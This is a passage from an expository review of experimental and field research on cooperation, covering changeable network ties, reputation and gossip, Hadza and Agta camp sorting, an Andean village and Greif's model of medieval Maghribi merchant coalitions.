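Cooperators formed one dense core, and defectors were scattered around its edge with a few short-lived ties rather than forming a separate community. Sohn and colleagues measured how close each person was to the core by repeatedly removing everyone with at most one tie until only people with two or more remained, then everyone with at most two, and so on. The later a person drops out, the closer they are to the core. Someone whose ten partners have no other ties drops out at the first stage. As the game went on, the people who cooperated most were increasingly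 found near the core.

At first defectors earned more than cooperators, but later cooperators overtook them. Defectors made more proposals but formed fewer ties, and most of those ended in mutual defection.

Because ties were costly, cooperators who already had enough partners had little reason to add more. This protected the core, but it also shut out some early defectors who later tried to cooperate. With the lower cost, a cooperator with six partners gains from a seventh only if the chance that the newcomer cooperates is above 65%. With the higher cost, the chance must be above 82% for a cooperator with four partners to gain from a fifth. Players could not see how a stranger had treated others, so reformed free-riders had no way to show that they had changed.

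The number of people who cooperated with all their partners rose from 48 in round one to 78 in round 17. Over the same period, the number who defected against all their partners fell from 45 to 36, those who cooperated with only some from 47 to 34, and those with no partners from ten to two. These totals don't show how many individual defectors became cooperators. In the last round, 108 of the 150 people defected against all their partners.

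### Choosing whom to help

In *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, Wardil and Hauert (2016) let players give help without getting any in return. They divided 276 students at the University of British Columbia into groups of 17 to 39, with no ties at the start. In each round, players could start or stop helping up to two people. A giver paid 1 token a round for each person they helped, and that person received 2. Help continued until the giver stopped it, and the recipient could not refuse. Players could see how many people each player helped and how much each earned. In one version they could also see who was helping them. The game lasted 60 rounds, but players had been told it would last 100 on average, so they did not know when it would end.

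Helping spread quickly and lasted. By the end, each player was helping an average of 62% of the others in the version where players could not see their helpers and 69% in the version where they could, but this difference was not significant. In the first version, 71% of ties were mutual, compared with 90% in the second.

The networks did not divide into a core and a periphery. Players who helped more people also received help from more people. Wardil and Hauert found no player who earned more by cutting back on help, and none who became completely isolated. However, the data cannot show whether players lost help because they gave less, or gave less because they were receiving less.

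Players paid more consistent attention to earnings than to generosity. About 60% of new help went to people who earned less than the giver. When players stopped helping someone, that person earned more than they did in 67% of cases if players could not see who was helping them, and in 59% if they could. Wardil and Hauert conclude that players disliked unequal payoffs.

This dislike can discipline free-riders without anyone intending it. Among players who receive help from ten people, one who helps nobody earns 20 tokens a round, while one who helps ten earns 10. A player who stops helping the highest earners will therefore tend to drop the free-rider first. But the same rule can also penalize generous players. When players could see their helpers and stopped helping someone who was also helping them, the person they dropped was the more generous of the two in 73% of cases. Everyone in this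 experiment could choose whom to help, so we cannot tell from it how much of the cooperation came from that choice.

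## What raises cooperation: reputation, changeable ties or the people involved

In most of the network experiments so far, players who could change their ties could also see how others had behaved, including people they had never played with. Higher cooperation might therefore come from being able to drop a partner, from players protecting their reputations, or from the kind of people who took part. Several experiments vary these causes separately.

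### Clusters that nobody chose

When players choose their ties, cooperators often end up in clusters, where a player's partners are also each other's partners. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether clusters raise cooperation when an experimenter imposes them. Their games on Amazon Mechanical Turk had 24 players, each with five fixed neighbours, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The software increased each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and the five neighbours.

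The experiment used five networks with different clustering coefficients, meaning the share of possible ties among a player's neighbours that exist. The coefficient was 1.00 in a network of four separate groups of six and 0.09 in a random network. Players could not tell the networks apart because each player always saw five neighbours.

In 23 games, contributions fell in much the same way in all five networks. Games that started with higher contributions usually continued to have higher contributions, but the network cannot have caused differences in the first round, because nobody had yet seen what the others did. Suri and Watts argue that such first-round differences explain why an earlier experiment by Alessandra Cassar seemed to show that the shape of the network matters.

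They then ran 30 games in which computer programs secretly filled four of the 24 positions and either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Groups with generous programs gave more than all-human groups, and groups with free-riding programs gave less, so people were behaving like conditional cooperators. The programs had about the same effect in the separate groups as in the random network. Neighbours' contributions did become more alike, but this lowered contributions near a free-rider as well as raising them near a cooperator.

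In another 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the four generous programs next to each other in pairs. People with two of them as neighbours gave less than people with one, but more than people with none. Suri and Watts think some people free-ride when others are already giving a lot. People two steps away from the programs gave slightly less than in the all-human games, so generosity did not spread beyond direct neighbours.

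These results fit Bergstrom's arithmetic, because assigning players to positions at random leaves assortment at about zero, however tightly clustered the network is. Clusters in changeable networks differ because cooperators have picked or kept each other. Still, Suri and Watts could have missed a small effect, since they ran only three to eight all-human games per network.

Fixed networks can support more cooperation when the benefit of cooperating is large enough relative to its cost. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) examines the condition derived by Ohtsuki and colleagues, that the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the number of neighbours each person has. In many of these games the benefit is twice the cost, so networks where people have two or more neighbours do not meet the condition.

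### Changeable ties with and without reputation

In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) used one experiment to vary the starting network, players' ability to change ties and their information about strangers. Groups of about 25 people on Mechanical Turk played for 16 rounds. As in Rand and colleagues' game, a cooperator paid 50 units to give a partner 100. Players began with about four partners each, in either a random or a clustered network.

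In the changeable networks, players could cut a tie after each round, propose a new one, and accept or refuse proposals from others. Some players knew nothing about the strangers they might connect with. Others saw how often every stranger had cooperated, and a third group saw this only for the partners of their partners. In some games players made one choice for all their partners, and in others they chose separately for each.

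The experiment's total of 2,675 participants probably counts people once for each game they played. *Want people to work together?* (Crane, 2018), an Ohio State University press article, gives the number of different people as 810 and mentions that some played several times.

When players made one choice for all partners, those with changeable ties cooperated more than those with fixed ties. Information about strangers affected whom players chose as partners but not how much they cooperated. Starting in a clustered network was associated with more cooperation when ties were fixed, but not when they could change. Suri and Watts did not find this association with fixed ties. Neither experiment had many games for each kind of network. Suri and Watts' players could give any amount from 0 to 10, while the players here either cooperated or did not.

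In *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021), reputation had no effect on cooperation in the main changeable networks, but cooperation there was already above 95%, which left little room for reputation to raise it. Reputation also had no effect in supplementary conditions, which were probably the 30 networks where players could change ties only slowly.

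Most surprisingly, cooperation was as high in fixed networks where players chose separately for each partner as it was in changeable networks. A player who can stop cooperating with one free-rider without hurting anyone else may not need to cut the tie.

But the same team got a different result with students at two American universities. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, had 334 people play in 20 networks, again choosing separately for each partner. Each network played 12 rounds with fixed ties, 12 with changeable ties and 12 with only half the ties changeable, in random order. Players could replace one partner every three rounds. In half the networks, players saw how often possible new partners had cooperated. The table shows cooperation in the last three rounds.

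| Ties | No information about strangers | Information about strangers |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 70% | 73% |
| Half changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All changeable | 92% | 98% |

Changeable ties raised cooperation by 22 to 25 percentage points, and information about strangers raised it by 3 to 6. Both effects were statistically significant. The 3-point gain from information in fixed networks may be due to chance or a habit carried over from other rounds, because players there could not choose new partners.

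Fehl and colleagues also found that people who played a separate game with each partner cooperated more when they could break ties. The 2018 online experiment, which found equal cooperation in fixed and changeable networks, therefore looks like the exception, though nobody has explained why its result differed.

Being able to replace some partners also raised cooperation towards the others. In networks where half of the ties could change, players cooperated in 81% of their choices towards partners they could not replace and 89% towards those they could. Both rates were higher than in fully fixed networks, even when players could not build a reputation, so Harrell and colleagues suggest that cooperative habits spill over from one kind of tie to the other.

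They also found that the odds of a player cooperating were about 2.8 times as high in the round after a partner dropped them, including towards partners who couldn't leave. But the effect was brief, and players dropped two, three or four rounds earlier were no more cooperative than others.

### Prosocial and selfish players

Most network experiments infer people's types from their choices in the game, which also depend on the rules. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, measured type beforehand. They gave 1,174 people a nine-item questionnaire on social value orientation, which is how much weight someone gives to other people's outcomes. They classed 592 as prosocial and 475 as egoists, and could not classify the other 107. An average of about 26 days later, 360 of the people with a clear type played in networks of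 12. Each network held only prosocial people, only egoists or six of each, and players did not know that their answers had any bearing on the grouping.

Each network played 12 rounds with fixed ties and 12 with changeable ties, in random order. The payoffs were 4, 7, 1 and −1, and players chose separately for each partner. Everyone began with three partners. In the changeable version, players could drop one partner after each round and get a random new one they knew nothing about. A player dropped by someone else got no replacement.

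The table shows how many times higher the odds of cooperating were with changeable ties than with fixed ones, calculated from the statistical model's coefficients.

| | Networks of one type | Mixed networks |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial players | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Egoists | 1.9 (not significant) | 1.8 (not significant) |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that changeable ties promote cooperation only among prosocial people, but the table supports a weaker claim. The estimated gains for egoists are also positive, and their lack of statistical significance does not establish that they differ from the significant gains among prosocial people. Egoists may have responded less, or the experiment may have been too small to detect their response.

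A selfish player who thought ahead would have had a reason to cooperate early on. Players dropped 41% of partners who had defected and 15% of those who had cooperated. If these are the chances of losing a partner in any round, defecting once in the first round earns 3 extra points but raises the chance of losing the partner by 26 percentage points. A partner who keeps cooperating and has a 15% chance of leaving each round is worth about 22 points over the remaining rounds, so the expected loss from defecting is nearly 6 points. This rough estimate suggests that the egoists who defected early were short-sighted.

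Prosocial players kept their partners for almost one round longer than egoists, and their more frequent cooperation fully accounted for the difference. In the mixed networks, prosocial players had gained about half a tie on average by the end, while egoists had lost about a third of a tie. Prosocial players also ended up with more partners of their own type. New partners were random, so this sorting came entirely from players dropping partners, much as in the model where strangers cannot recognise each other but bad partnerships end early.

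Prosocial players also earned more when ties were changeable than when they were fixed, by about 4 points per round in networks of their own type and about 2 in mixed networks. Egoists gained about 1 point, which was not significant.

Prosocial people needed changeable ties to keep cooperation high, even when the experimenters had grouped them only with other prosocial people. Melamed and colleagues think the obstacle is trust. A prosocial player who fears exploitation may defect in an early round, and the partner, who cannot know the reason, then defects in return. Such cycles of retaliation were 75% less likely with changeable ties. In St. Gallen, by contrast, high contributors kept giving nearly everything in fixed groups, but those students knew what their partners had contributed before.

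### What players must know before they can drop anyone

In all these "no reputation" conditions, players still knew what each partner had just done. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* that this knowledge is itself a form of reputation. Players have a strong reason to cooperate if they know their partners can see a defection before deciding which ties to cut.

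Their own 2015 experiment had included a version that withheld individual players' past choices. The 243 participants played 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25 and could cut ties and propose new ones. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other outcome gave 0 points. Depending on the version, players saw each group member's last one, three or five choices, or no individual choices. Players who saw no individual choices learned how many of their partners had cooperated but not which ones.

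When players could not see each other's past choices, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 20%, while players formed about 85% of all possible ties. When they could, cooperation stayed at roughly 50% to 60%. Seeing one past choice sustained almost as much cooperation as seeing five. Players judged a possible partner by combining that person's most recent choice with their average over the visible rounds.

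Much of the disagreement is about what counts as reputation. The 2018 online experiment hid strangers' records but left players their direct experience of their own partners, while the 2015 experiment removed both:

| Experiment with changeable ties | Players knew what each partner had done | Players knew what strangers had done | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuesta and colleagues, 2015, no information | no | no | fell to about 20% |
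| Cuesta and colleagues, 2015, with information | yes | yes | stayed at 50–60% |
| Melamed and colleagues, 2018, no reputation | yes | no | above 95% |
| Melamed and colleagues, 2018, with reputation | yes | yes | above 95% |
| Harrell and colleagues, no reputation | yes | no | 92% |
| Harrell and colleagues, with reputation | yes | yes | 98% |

Being able to drop a partner is of little use to players who cannot tell which partner defected. Once they can tell, information about what strangers have done seems to add only a little.

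The payoffs also differed. As Tsvetkova points out, cooperators and defectors in the 2015 experiment both earned zero from a defecting partner, so even a well-informed cooperator gained nothing directly by cutting the tie. In the 2018 online game, the same tie cost a cooperator 50 units a round. This difference may explain why cooperation with full information was so much lower in the 2015 experiment, and that explanation fits Wang and colleagues' results with modified payoffs.

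Reputation may matter more for who gains from cooperation than for how much of it there is. Tsvetkova compared versions of several partner-choice experiments with and without reputational information. Information strengthened the link between cooperating and earning more in 12 of the 15 comparisons that remained after excluding eight in which nearly everyone cooperated. It did the same in simulations with fixed strategies, because cooperators could keep persistent defectors out.

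Players may also need to see the network itself. PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* describes a network game that Edoardo Gallo and Chang Yan ran with 364 people. Its four versions differed in how much players knew about the network's ties and about others' past actions. According to Tsvetkova, cooperators clustered together only when players had both kinds of knowledge.

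### Competing to be chosen

People have a reason to look generous when they know that others will pick partners by their records, even before anyone has dropped them. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer (2007) tested this by having people play a cooperative game in front of someone who might later play with one of them. People gave more when the observer could choose between them, and observers tended to choose the more generous one. Barclay and Willer call this competitive altruism. Observers were more sceptical of generosity when the giver stood to gain from displaying it.

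Competition to be chosen differs from the exit threat because players may give more than their current partners require, to outdo rivals. It could explain why some defectors in Rand and colleagues' experiment switched to cooperation in the early rounds. It also makes it harder to tell whether a free-rider has reformed, since a free-rider who wants to be chosen behaves just like a cooperator until the choice is made.

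### Gossip

Outside the laboratory, people can rarely look up a stranger's past choices and learn about them mostly through gossip. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz (2014) let people in a public goods game send information about a group member to that person's next group. In one version, the new group could exclude the person. People readily passed on information, and groups used it to exclude those who had behaved selfishly. Contributions rose, and those who had been excluded later gave about as much as everyone else.

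That is evidence of changed behaviour as well as separation. But as with expulsion votes, the excluded people came back to a game in which others could still talk about them, so the result does not show how they would have behaved otherwise.

Gossip can also be wrong. Takács and colleagues distinguish lies meant to damage a rival from honest mistakes in passing on or interpreting a story. They cite evidence that listeners guard against lies by giving more weight to a story that several independent sources confirm and considering how well the gossiper and target get along.

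Even accurate gossip needs a rule for interpreting what people did. If a cooperator refuses to help a known free-rider, observers who simply count refusals will think less of the cooperator. Theorists have compared rules for assigning reputations on which everyone agrees, and found that only eight maintain cooperation while withstanding mutations and errors of observation. Takács and colleagues list what these "leading eight" have in common:

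- People with a good reputation keep it when they cooperate with others in good standing.
- Anyone who defects against a person in good standing gets a bad reputation.
- People in good standing do not lose it by defecting against someone with a bad reputation.
- A person with a bad reputation can recover by cooperating with people in good standing.

The third condition protects those who refuse a free-rider, and the last gives free-riders a reason to change. These results come from models in which everyone has the same opinion of each person, and gossip rarely produces that agreement.

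A record can mislead even without gossip. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, players could spend money to make their past look more cooperative than it was. Overall cooperation hardly changed, but cheating was profitable. Gallo and colleagues found that uncertainty about reputations significantly reduced cooperation, made players more forgiving of defectors and encouraged opportunism. Records were uncertain for everyone in their study, while in the first some players could buy a better one, but the two games also differ in other respects.

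### When information or switching costs money

Checking a stranger's record usually takes time or money. In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) varied the price of checking in a game played by students in Lausanne. The students began with four partners and played for 15 rounds, though they knew only the minimum length. Each round they could cut a tie to any partner, whether that partner had cooperated or defected, or ask for a random new one. Before accepting a new tie, they could find out whether the other person had just cooperated or defected. This information was free in one version, and in the others it cost about half, or nearly all, of what a cooperator earns from a cooperative partner in one round.

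Cooperation started just below 50% in all three versions. In the final round it was about 80% when information was free, 55% at the lower price and 35% at the higher one. At the lower price, some groups mostly cooperated and others mostly defected. Defectors almost never paid for information, since they lost nothing when a partner defected. Cooperators checked 95% of new partners when information was free, less than 80% at the lower price and about 60% at the higher one, so defectors could more often find partners who did not know what they had done.

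Cooperators were probably too reluctant to pay to check strangers. The fee was due once, while a good tie could last many rounds, and two rounds with a cooperative partner would more than recover even the higher fee. Refusing to pay also hurt other players, because each unchecked stranger made defection a little safer.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2018 online experiment, in which players who knew nothing about strangers still cooperated almost all the time. The students in Lausanne could also cut ties to defectors, but each round they had to choose between cutting a tie and asking for a new one. The online players could do both, so the students may have been slower to replace bad partners. Antonioni and colleagues also divided only six sessions among the three prices, so a few unusual groups could have had a large influence.

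Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann (2014) charged players in a prisoner's dilemma for building new ties. Players then broke far fewer ties, and when the cost was high the network hardly changed, but cooperation remained as high as when switching was free. The researchers concluded that the possibility of losing a partner was enough to make people cooperate, and that sorting played only a minor part. This is unusually direct evidence for the exit threat, because the threat remained while most of the switching stopped.

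### Shared reputation without the power to leave

If reputation raised cooperation on its own, it should do so even among people who cannot change partners. Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie published a model in 1990 showing why it might. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested the model with 156 people in groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, the software matched every player with two of the other five for separate prisoner's dilemmas. A player earned 60 for defecting against a cooperator, 40 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In some groups players saw only the results of their own games, while in others they saw everyone's.

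In theory, whether cooperation lasts depends on how soon a defector meets someone who knows about the defection. Players who see only their own games meet any given person in 40% of rounds, so a cheated partner may have to wait to retaliate, and the defector can cheat others in the meantime. If everyone sees every game, all five other players can retaliate from the next round on. In an endless version of the game with shared information, conditional cooperation is an equilibrium if players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Without shared information, they must value it at least five-sevenths as much (about 0.71).

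In the experiment's pooled data, shared information made almost no difference to cooperation (p = 0.82). Cooperation was slightly lower with it at one university and slightly higher at another. In players' first meetings with each other, cooperation was a little lower with shared information at both universities, although the fear of a bad reputation should have raised it from the start. With only 26 groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected one as large as the 19 percentage points found in an earlier test of the same model by Anatol Rapoport and co-authors.

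Corten and colleagues suggest that shared information may spread the damage from a single defection. In a fixed network, a player who learns that someone has cheated cannot avoid the cheater and can only respond by defecting. Others see this second defection and may defect in turn. Players saw the whole history, so they could in principle have told retaliation from unprovoked defection, as the leading eight rules require, but with so much to follow, many may not have tried. In a changeable network, a player can respond to the same news by refusing a tie, which harms nobody else and leaves no defection on record.

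## Sorting among Hadza hunter-gatherers and Andean villagers

The Hadza of northern Tanzania can leave one camp and join another whenever they like, and researchers have recorded who lived with whom over several years. About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, and 200 to 300 of them still get most of their food by hunting and gathering around Lake Eyasi. They live in temporary camps of about 30 adults and children, usually from a few unrelated families. Camps move every four to eight weeks, depending on the available food and water, and they also merge and split. The Hadza own very little, so moving is easy.

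Hadza campmates share meat, tubers and childcare, so free-riders have plenty to exploit. The Hadza have no police or courts of their own, and in economic games they seldom pay to punish anyone. Leaving is therefore an obvious way to deal with a free-rider, as theories of partner choice assume. But free-riders can move too, and camps do not vote on newcomers, so free-riders might follow cooperators from camp to camp, as they followed them from group to group among the students in Karlsruhe.

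### Honey in a box

Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues studied 205 Hadza adults in 17 camps for *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers* (2012). Each person played a public goods game with the other adults in their camp, using straws of honey, a food the Hadza prize. Players received four straws each and decided in private how many to put in a box. The researchers added three straws for each one donated and divided the total equally among the players. In a camp of 12 players, which was about average, each donated straw returned a third of a straw to the donor and gave the others about 3.7 straws between them. People donated slightly more than half of their honey.

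Apicella and colleagues measured social ties in two ways. They showed people photographs of 517 Hadza adults and asked which people of their own sex they would like to live with after the current camp ended. Women named six people on average and men seven, and the people named could be from other camps. The researchers also gave everyone three more sticks of honey to pass on anonymously to campmates of their choice.

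Generous people were linked to generous people in both networks. For each extra stick that a person put in the box, each person they named as a future campmate gave 0.13 sticks more, and each person they gave honey to gave 0.21 more. In the gift network, the similarity extended to friends of friends. Contributions also varied more between camps, and less within them, than they did when Apicella and colleagues shuffled the contributions at random among all the players 1,000 times.

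However, generous people received no more nominations than others, as they would have if everyone preferred cooperative campmates. Taller and physically fitter people did receive more. The pattern instead resembles cooperators grouping with cooperators and defectors with defectors. Apicella and colleagues offer two explanations. Cooperators may choose one another, leaving defectors with whoever remains, or people may become more like those they spend time with.

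### Four visits, mostly different campmates

Repeated visits can help decide between these explanations. *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, 2018) combined the 2010 data with data from the same game played in 2013, 2014 and 2016. The four visits covered 56 camps and 383 people, 137 of whom took part in at least two years. Smith's 2019 dissertation, *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, describes this work in full.

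In every year, people in the same camp gave similar amounts. Smith measured this by the share of all variation in giving that lies between camps, which is 0 if every camp has the same average and 1 if everyone in a camp gives the same. Players earned the sticks they kept plus four times their camp's average donation, so someone who gave one stick more than another person lost that stick but tended to live in a more generous camp. Under this rule, generous people earned more on average across the whole population if the share was above one quarter. The last column is approximate because camps differed in size.

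| Year | Share of variation in giving that lay between camps | Difference in earnings for each extra stick given |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.26 | 0.04 more |
| 2013 | 0.33 | 0.32 more |
| 2014 | 0.24 | 0.04 less |
| 2016 | 0.39 | 0.56 more |

Generous people did about as well as others in two of the years and better in the other two, even though on average only 22% of a person's campmates were still living with them at the next visit.

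If people have a stable level of generosity and choose their camps by it, those who gave a lot on one visit should give a lot on the next, and people who gave similar amounts should be more likely to end up together. Smith and colleagues found neither. Among 143 pairs of consecutive observations, an extra stick given on one visit predicted no extra giving on the next, and the margin of error allows a carry-over of at most about a fifth of a stick. Among about 21,000 pairs of people, similar donations made no difference to the odds of sharing a camp at the next visit, while having already lived together raised them by 44%. If anything, people who had given more kept slightly fewer of their old campmates.

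The best predictor of how much a person gave was how much their current campmates gave. For each extra stick the others gave on average, a person gave about half a stick more. The Hadza results suggest that a woman who gave one stick in 2013, in a camp where everybody gave about one, would give about two in 2014 if she then lived among people giving three. She would still give one if her generosity were fixed.

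### Influence, shared luck and the exit threat

Camps differ in how much their members give, so a person's donation tends to resemble their campmates'. This resemblance does not by itself show that campmates influence one another. The other two main possible explanations are that people choose campmates who give similar amounts, and that campmates share surroundings, such as a good week's hunting that makes a whole camp generous.

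In 2013, 76 of the players also gambled with honey sticks, which let Smith and colleagues check whether shared surroundings could explain the clustering. Gambling affects nobody else, but the amounts gambled clustered by camp just as donations did. Something about the camps, perhaps recent luck with food, may therefore have affected both decisions. Donations still clustered after the researchers adjusted for gambling, but only just more than chance would produce.

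Influence is nonetheless plausible. The Hadza have strong norms of sharing, and people who adjust to their campmates behave like the conditional cooperators in laboratory games. Defection also spread between neighbours in the networks that Jordan and colleagues analysed. To separate influence from shared luck, researchers would need data from before and after people move. If newcomers shift toward their camp's level while the residents stay put, influence is the likelier cause. If everyone's giving changes suddenly, the cause is more likely their surroundings. Experimenters can rule out choice by assigning people to groups at random, but they can't do that with Hadza camps.

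The data count against sorting by lasting dispositions, but they don't rule out shorter-term sorting, because the visits were one to three years apart and camps move every few weeks. Someone could be generous for a season, live with other generous people, and change before the researchers returned. People might also leave whichever camp is stingy at the moment, even if no one has a fixed type.

The Hadza data provide less evidence about the exit threat. People might give as much as their campmates do because the others could leave. Smith doubts this, arguing that strong sharing norms make campmates interchangeable, so people gain nothing by leaving one for another. But camps differed in generosity on every visit, and people would have gained by moving to a more generous one, at least in the honey game. To test the threat, researchers would need to know why people left, and the visits were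 too far apart to record that.

The lack of stable generosity among the Hadza may not hold elsewhere. In laboratory studies with Western participants, people who cooperate on one occasion are somewhat more likely to cooperate on another. Smith suggests that the difference may come from the longer gaps between the Hadza games, or from the Hadza playing with different people each time, all of whom they knew. A four-stick decision made once a year is also a rough measure that can miss a modest tendency to be generous.

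### Whom people want to live with

In 2016, Smith also asked the Hadza in 12 camps to rank photographs of their campmates by generosity, honesty, how hard they worked for food and, for men, hunting ability. They also ranked their campmates by how much they would like to live with them after moving. The table shows how much people agreed with each other and how much each trait mattered for men. The last column compares the highest- and lowest-ranked men on each trait in the largest camp.

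| Trait | Average correlation between two people's rankings, in a camp of eight | Places gained as a preferred campmate |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Honesty | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Hard work | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Hunting ability | 0.23 | 2.4 |

People agreed a little on who hunted well and hardly at all on who was generous. Two refused to rank anyone for honesty, saying everyone in their camp was a liar. This disagreement makes it hard to sort by reputation, as imperfect labels do in Bergstrom's model. People may disagree because generosity varies from week to week, as the honey game suggests, or because a person is generous to some campmates and stingy with others. In the second case, each judge may be right about their own dealings.

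Hunting ability seemed to matter more than generosity, although Smith's model gives only an 82% probability that it did. The rankings may overstate the preference for generous campmates, because the same person ranked both others' traits and their own preferences, and people tend to think well of those they like. Men and women whom others wanted as campmates had no more living children than the rest, so Smith found no sign of the reproductive benefit that an evolutionary theory of partner choice requires.

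Smith and Apicella (2020), in *Partner choice in human evolution*, added data from a 2019 visit, for a total of 156 people in 17 camps. In 2016, people preferred both generous campmates and good hunters, and the preference for good hunters was probably stronger. By 2019, the preference for generous people had grown and was stronger than the preference for good foragers. There was also weak evidence that people with more experience of schools, jobs or village life cared more about generosity.

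Smith, Mabulla and Apicella (2022), in *Hadza hunter–gatherers with greater exposure to other cultures share more with generous campmates*, found the same difference in behaviour. Ninety-two Hadza ranked their campmates and then shared resources with them. Those with more outside exposure favoured campmates they considered generous, while those with less exposure favoured them only slightly. The researchers suggest that where strong norms make everyone share, there is little reason to seek out generous partners. Outside such norms, people differ more in their willingness to share, so choosing carefully is more useful. If so, partner choice becomes more important as sharing norms weaken. But the people with more exposure had sought out village life or were born near it, so they may differ from the others in some other way that explains the result.

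A generous disposition may also explain less of Hadza sharing than it seems to. In 2019, researchers gave 117 Hadza adults in 11 camps more or fewer tokens, representing food, than another member of the community. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, players could then anonymously share tokens or take more for themselves. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) conclude that people objected to inequality mainly when they had less. If that holds in daily life, much of the sharing in a camp depends on campmates who expect it, which would explain why people's giving changes when their campmates change.

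### Foragers in the Philippines

The Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, also live in camps whose membership changes. Daniel Smith, Mark Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, recorded actual sharing and ran two experimental games in several camps. People shared more reciprocally in camps with more stable membership. Freedom to move thus has a drawback, also found in models where players can leave, because people who expect to part soon have less reason to return a favour.

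A second study, Daniel Smith and colleagues' *A friend in need is a friend indeed* (2018), tested whether cooperative Agta direct their gifts to one another. Need, rather than cooperative sorting, predicted who received resources in the experiment. People who give to the needy will sometimes help someone who gives little, because people with little have little to give. This may be insurance against a bad week, even though it looks like a failure to exclude free-riders.

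Some foragers do choose partners by generosity. Smith's dissertation cites work on the Martu of Australia, who prefer to hunt with people who share more food, regardless of hunting skill. Sorting by generosity may be easier on hunting trips, which involve a few chosen companions, than in camps, where whole families gather for many reasons.

### Reputation in an Andean village

Andean villagers would lose more by moving away than the Hadza would. In *Collective Action, Reputation, and Social Support Networks in the Andes*, Lyle studied a community in southern Peru that owns herds, gardens and other resources in common. Each member is tempted to leave the work to the others, and the community does not punish those who do. Lyle asked how the work still gets done, and mapped the networks through which people help each other with farming, give health advice and share food.

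Lyle and Eric Alden Smith reported in 2014 that villagers with a reputation for cooperating had more social ties, and other researchers have found the same among farmers in Dominica. Partner choice can therefore operate without anyone leaving the village. Even shirkers still benefit from the common herd, but each household decides whom to help privately, so a shirker may have fewer people to turn to. This resembles the experiments in which players choose their ties, except that the ties here are separate from the public good.

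Social ties could also be the cause of a good reputation rather than the result. A person with many friends has more people to speak well of them, and a household with plenty of help can more easily spare time for communal work. The link between reputation and ties also does not show whether shirkers with few ties began to contribute.

Following the same people for years can help show which way influence runs. In *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues (2019) tracked men's cooperation partners over eight years. Men tended to choose relatives, men who had chosen them, and partners of their existing partners. Beyond that, men of higher status gained more partners over time, and men gained status by cooperating with those above them. A single survey could not have shown that both effects operated in the same village.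 But status is not the same as generosity, so the result does not establish that cooperators attract partners because they cooperate.

Reputations can also be mixed in settled communities. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports on communities in Colombia, where people rated each other and played games that involved giving and punishing. In the coastal and highland communities, people whom many rated as generous were also rated as selfish by many. In a lowland community, people with a generous reputation were more likely to be punished. People whom many considered selfish attracted punishment but also slightly more gifts, probably because the poorest cannot afford to look generous, so refusing to partner with anyone considered selfish would also exclude some people who are merely poor.

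*Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship*, a 2025 study of student networks, found a pattern close to the original Hadza one. Students did not gain friends by cooperating, but generous and selfish students were less likely to be friends with each other.

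## Merchants who refuse to deal with cheats

People in a camp or village can at least watch one another share, but a merchant who sends goods overseas for an agent to sell cannot see the sale. The agent can keep the goods, report a lower price than he got or neglect the work, and a merchant who expects this will not send anything.

In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants from North Africa, relied on agents throughout the Muslim Mediterranean. Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that an agent who cheated one of these merchants lost the chance to work for any of them. He called this arrangement a coalition and analysed it with a game-theoretic model in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993).

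### What it costs to keep an agent honest

The model has many merchants and even more agents. A merchant offers an agent a wage, and the agent either earns it honestly or keeps the merchant's goods. The merchant then decides whether to employ the agent again. Sometimes the two part for unrelated reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a change in trade routes. All agents are equally ready to cheat if it pays, so there are no honest or dishonest types for merchants to tell apart. Agents stay honest only because merchants may refuse to hire them, and most of that threat comes from merchants they have not harmed.

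Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates the model in a few equations. Call the wage *W*, the gain from cheating *G*, and the earnings of an agent without a post *e*. A post ends for unrelated reasons with chance *s* per period, and an honest agent without a post finds one with chance *h*. As before, δ is the weight that agents put on the next period's payoff. An honest agent's expected lifetime earnings are *V* with a post and *U* without one, where

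*V* = *W* + δ[(1 − *s*)*V* + *sU*] and

*U* = *hV* + (1 − *h*)(*e* + δ*U*).

An agent who cheats takes *G* at once. If nobody ever hires him again, he earns *e* in each later period, so he stays honest if

*V* ≥ *G* + δ*e*/(1 − δ).

If only the cheated merchant refuses him, he can look for a new post like anyone else, and he stays honest only if

*V* ≥ *G* + δ*U*.

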